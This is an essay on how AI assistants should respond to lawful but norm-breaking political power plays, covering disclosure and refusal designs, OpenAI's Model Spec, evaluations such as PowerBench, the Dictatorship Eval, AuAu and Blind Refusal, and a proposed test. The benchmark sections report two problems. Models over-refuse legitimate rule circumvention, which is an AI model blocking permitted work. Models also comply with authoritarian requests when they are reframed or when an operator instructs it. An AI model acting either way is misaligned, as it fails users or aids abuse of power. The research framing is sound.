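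The statute protecting inspectors general requires case-specific reasons for removal, so a plan to replace all of them needs a genuine reason for each. An AI that invented those reasons would be helping the White House evade the statute. A list of norms would probably include the one against mass dismissals, since two presidents retreated after breaking it, but whoever wrote the list would have to decide whether that norm survived 2025. An AI that asked about accountability could propose keeping each inspector general until the Senate confirms a successor.

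Disclosure fails when an official asks the AI to search for charges against a politician, because the warning goes to the official and the politician who could be harmed never sees it. Even an investigation that ends without charges can make him lose an election. The law-only design isn't much better, because it depends on what the official admits. Prosecuting someone for his political opinions is unlawful, but an official who types only a name seems to be doing ordinary research. The AI should ask what complaint or evidence started the inquiry, and stop if there was none. It needn't treat a journalist the same way, because journalists can't bring charges.

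A combination therefore seems better than any single design. The AI would disclose the norm by default and refuse illegal requests, along with the few lawful ones that do very badly on the three questions. The search for charges is one of these. The lame-duck bill almost warrants refusal too, but its text is public and courts can review it, so disclosure is probably enough.

Disclosure has drawbacks too. A cynical official can use the AI's warning to prepare excuses, and he can delete it before anyone else reads the memo. If the AI warns about everything, people will stop reading the warnings.

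### What OpenAI tells its models about power

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI ruled out using its models for persecution, mass surveillance, or "eroding participation in civic processes" (OpenAI, 2025). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, reports that the October 2026 revision left these prohibitions unchanged.

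The red lines would cover a plan to keep people from voting, and they might cover the search for charges if it amounts to persecution. They don't clearly cover the other three requests, which move power between officials and leave everyone free to vote. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) opposes AI whose benefits or control are "concentrated in the hands of a few", but that concerns power over AI, not power within a government.

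The 2026 revision of OpenAI's Model Spec adds a default of following relevant social and professional norms, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). A constitutional convention could count as a professional norm for senators, though the phrase more naturally refers to the customs of doctors or lawyers. Most of the rules are defaults that users and developers can change (Constantin, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, 2026), so an aide could presumably tell the model to ignore Senate customs.

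In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address. A passage Mowshowitz quotes tells the model to consider how a user might respond to "overlooked consequences", but warns that a model which privately decides what someone really wants "undermines human agency by substituting its own judgment". Applied to the lame-duck bill, this would let the model point out the norm and leave the decision to the legislator, somewhat like the disclosure design. OpenAI admits that its models don't yet fully follow the Spec, so tests are needed to find out what they actually do.

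### What current models do

The largest relevant test, *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, October 2026), sent 768 English requests to 24 models, half from American developers and half from Chinese ones. The models refused 3.1 percent of requests in which the user wanted to gain power without taking it from anyone, 14.5 percent of requests to reduce someone else's power without the user gaining any, and 23.6 percent of power grabs, in which the user takes power from someone else. Each model's refusal rates followed this order, although overall rates ranged from about 1 to 35 percent.

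The models refused 13.8 percent of power-grab requests when an individual would lose power and 41.3 percent when a whole society would. They also refused requests about shifting power more often when the setting was government. This suggests that models respond to who would be harmed, and hardball is dangerous partly because of whom it harms.

But PowerBench doesn't test legality, because its requests don't specify the means. A request to take a rival's job, for example, could be met by doing better work or by blackmail. Martorell and colleagues left out the means deliberately, so that a model couldn't refuse because of them, but whether an act is hardball depends on the means. Refusals also partly reflected a general tendency to refuse, since models that often refused power grabs also tended to refuse the control requests, which shifted no power but raised other concerns. And an answer that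 gave real help after a warning counted as help, so a model that disclosed the norm before helping would score the same as one that helped without mentioning it.

In *The Dictatorship Eval*, Hall tested five models in March 2026 on 138 scenarios based on the methods of past authoritarians. When the requests were direct, Claude and ChatGPT resisted all of them and Gemini resisted most. Grok complied with half, and DeepSeek with nearly 80 percent. All five models resisted less when Hall presented requests in some other ways, so a high score on direct requests is weak evidence of how a model will behave in ordinary office work. Other AI models scored the responses, and newer models have since replaced the ones he tested.

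Most of the examples Hall describes are far more extreme than hardball, such as tracking protesters with facial recognition or scoring citizens on their loyalty. Grok complied with the one closest to hardball, a request to design a court reform that would end judicial independence "while appearing to modernize the judiciary". A real government would leave out that phrase and ask for two more judges and a lower retirement age. It is much harder to judge whether a plausible reform hides a bad purpose than to recognize one that is stated.

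A model's attitudes are also a poor guide to what it will help with. *AuAu* (Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich, 2026) gave 17 models questionnaires that psychologists use to measure authoritarian attitudes in people. All the models gave a substantial share of authoritarian answers, but they expressed such views much less often in realistic writing tasks about politics. Neither the questionnaires nor the writing tasks tested whether a model would help an official take power. More worryingly, a simple authoritarian instruction from whoever runs the system made 15 of the 17 models more authoritarian, and a government that runs its own AI system could write such an instruction.

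One of the traits in those questionnaires is conventionalism, a strong attachment to traditional social norms. Respect for custom is therefore not a reliable sign of democratic values, and an AI can have too much of it. *Blind Refusal* tested for this opposite error with 1,290 invented cases. Most involved a rule that was unjust, absurd, wrongly applied or imposed without authority, and others involved a sound rule that the user had a good reason to break. The 18 model configurations refused 75.4 percent of requests to get around such rules. They discussed what was wrong with the rule in 57.5 percent of cases, so they often refused even after noticing the problem.

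These cases involve people trying to get around a rule imposed by a government, employer, landlord or other authority, not officials seeking more power. They also exclude rules that a reasonable person could defend, whereas reasonable people usually defend both sides of a dispute over hardball. Still, the result counts against the list design. A model that refuses to help a tenant evade an absurd rule might also have refused to help H. H. Asquith threaten the House of Lords in 1910, because he was breaking a convention.

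### Would refusals give developers a veto?

The main objection to any design that refuses lawful requests is that it gives private companies power over elected officials. Voters can't remove the employees who wrote a model's instructions the way they can remove a governor. When Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused it of trying to "seize veto power" over military decisions. Hall sets out the general argument that elections and courts already govern officials, and that the same request can describe repression or ordinary administration depending on facts unavailable to the model.

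The developer has no real veto today, because an official who gets a refusal can write the memo himself or use another model, and models differ a lot in what they refuse. This will become less true if agencies replace most of their staff with AI from one supplier.

A better reply is that human staff can refuse lawful orders too. An AI that does anything lawful removes this obstacle, so designing it that way is also a political choice. But a prosecutor who refuses uses his own judgment about one case, while a popular model could make the same mistaken refusal in thousands of offices on the same day, and no committee could call it to testify.

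The objection also assumes that developers are independent of governments. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, gave ten models political requests that were identical except for the country involved. Chinese-developed models were much more likely to refuse when the country was China. The experiment can't show that regulation caused this, but we would expect it if developers adapted to their governments. A ruling party could similarly press an American company to make its models refuse the opposition's hardball and help with its own. That would be worse than a company veto because it would favor whoever is already in office.

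Hall thinks models should get better at recognizing what they are helping to build, while democratic institutions, regulators and contracts determine what should happen as a result. That seems right for most hardball. It favors disclosure, which leaves the decision with the official. For the few legal requests that an AI should refuse, the developer should publish the rule in advance, and a legislature should be able to replace it. Agencies would then know what they were buying, and voters could hold someone responsible for the rule.

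The veto objection is strongest for the nominee memo, because senators have a clear power, the public can see how they use it, and the two parties disagree about the norm. The objection is much weaker for the search for charges, since winning an election doesn't give anyone a mandate to pick a defendant and then look for a crime.

### A test that isolates the norm

None of these benchmarks shows whether a model detects that a lawful act breaks a norm. A test could check this by changing one detail at a time. The lame-duck bill suits such a test because its start date can change while almost all of its text stays the same.

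| Contents of the bill | Starts after the next election for governor | Starts before the new governor takes office |
|---|---|---|
| Only provisions that courts would uphold | Lawful, no clear breach | Lawful, breaks a norm |
| Adds a provision that the state's top court has already struck down | Unlawful, no clear breach | Unlawful, breaks a norm |

A model that checks only legality would treat the two bills in the top row alike, so the difference between a model's responses to them measures how much the norm affects its behavior. A model that warns about a norm in 60 percent of requests like the one on the top right and 55 percent of requests like the one on the top left has learned to add warnings but not to recognize hardball.

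The nominee memo can similarly have two versions, one in which the aide wants arguments for holding a hearing and then voting no, and one in which he wants arguments for holding no hearing. The request about the rival can start with an auditor's complaint in one version and with only a name in the other. The number of people who would lose power should stay the same within each pair, because PowerBench found that this number has a large effect on refusals.

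Testers should also write two versions of each request, with the parties swapped. People excuse hardball by their own side, and a model trained on their writing may do the same. Both versions should describe hypothetical future events, because swapping the parties in the Garland case would make the story false, and the model might correct it instead of answering. A third version could use an invented country with invented parties. Testers could then write one history in which the precedents for a norm are strong and another in which they are weak, and check whether the model's confidence changes.

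Martorell and colleagues used a simple measure of bias that would work here. It is (b−c)/(b+c), where b is the number of pairs in which the model refuses only the Republicans' request and c is the number in which it refuses only the Democrats'. The measure is 0 if the model is balanced and 1 or −1 if all the one-sided refusals are against the same party. If b is 12 and c is 4 in a test of 200 pairs, the measure is 0.5, which suggests a large bias, but the refusal rates for the two parties differ by only 4 percentage points. A report should give both numbers. It should do the same for warnings, because a model could help both parties equally often but add warnings for only one of them.

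Besides refusals, graders should record whether the model got the law right, named the norm, described the evidence accurately and offered a milder alternative. The test also needs some norms that deserve to be broken, such as a custom that keeps a minority out of office, so that a model can't score well by defending every tradition.

The hardest part of testing is deciding which answers are correct. A panel with members from both parties could apply the Jennings test to each scenario before seeing any model's response. If the panel agrees that a norm exists, graders can mark the model's description of it right or wrong. If the panel splits along party lines, graders can check only whether the model describes the dispute fairly and gives both parties the same answer.
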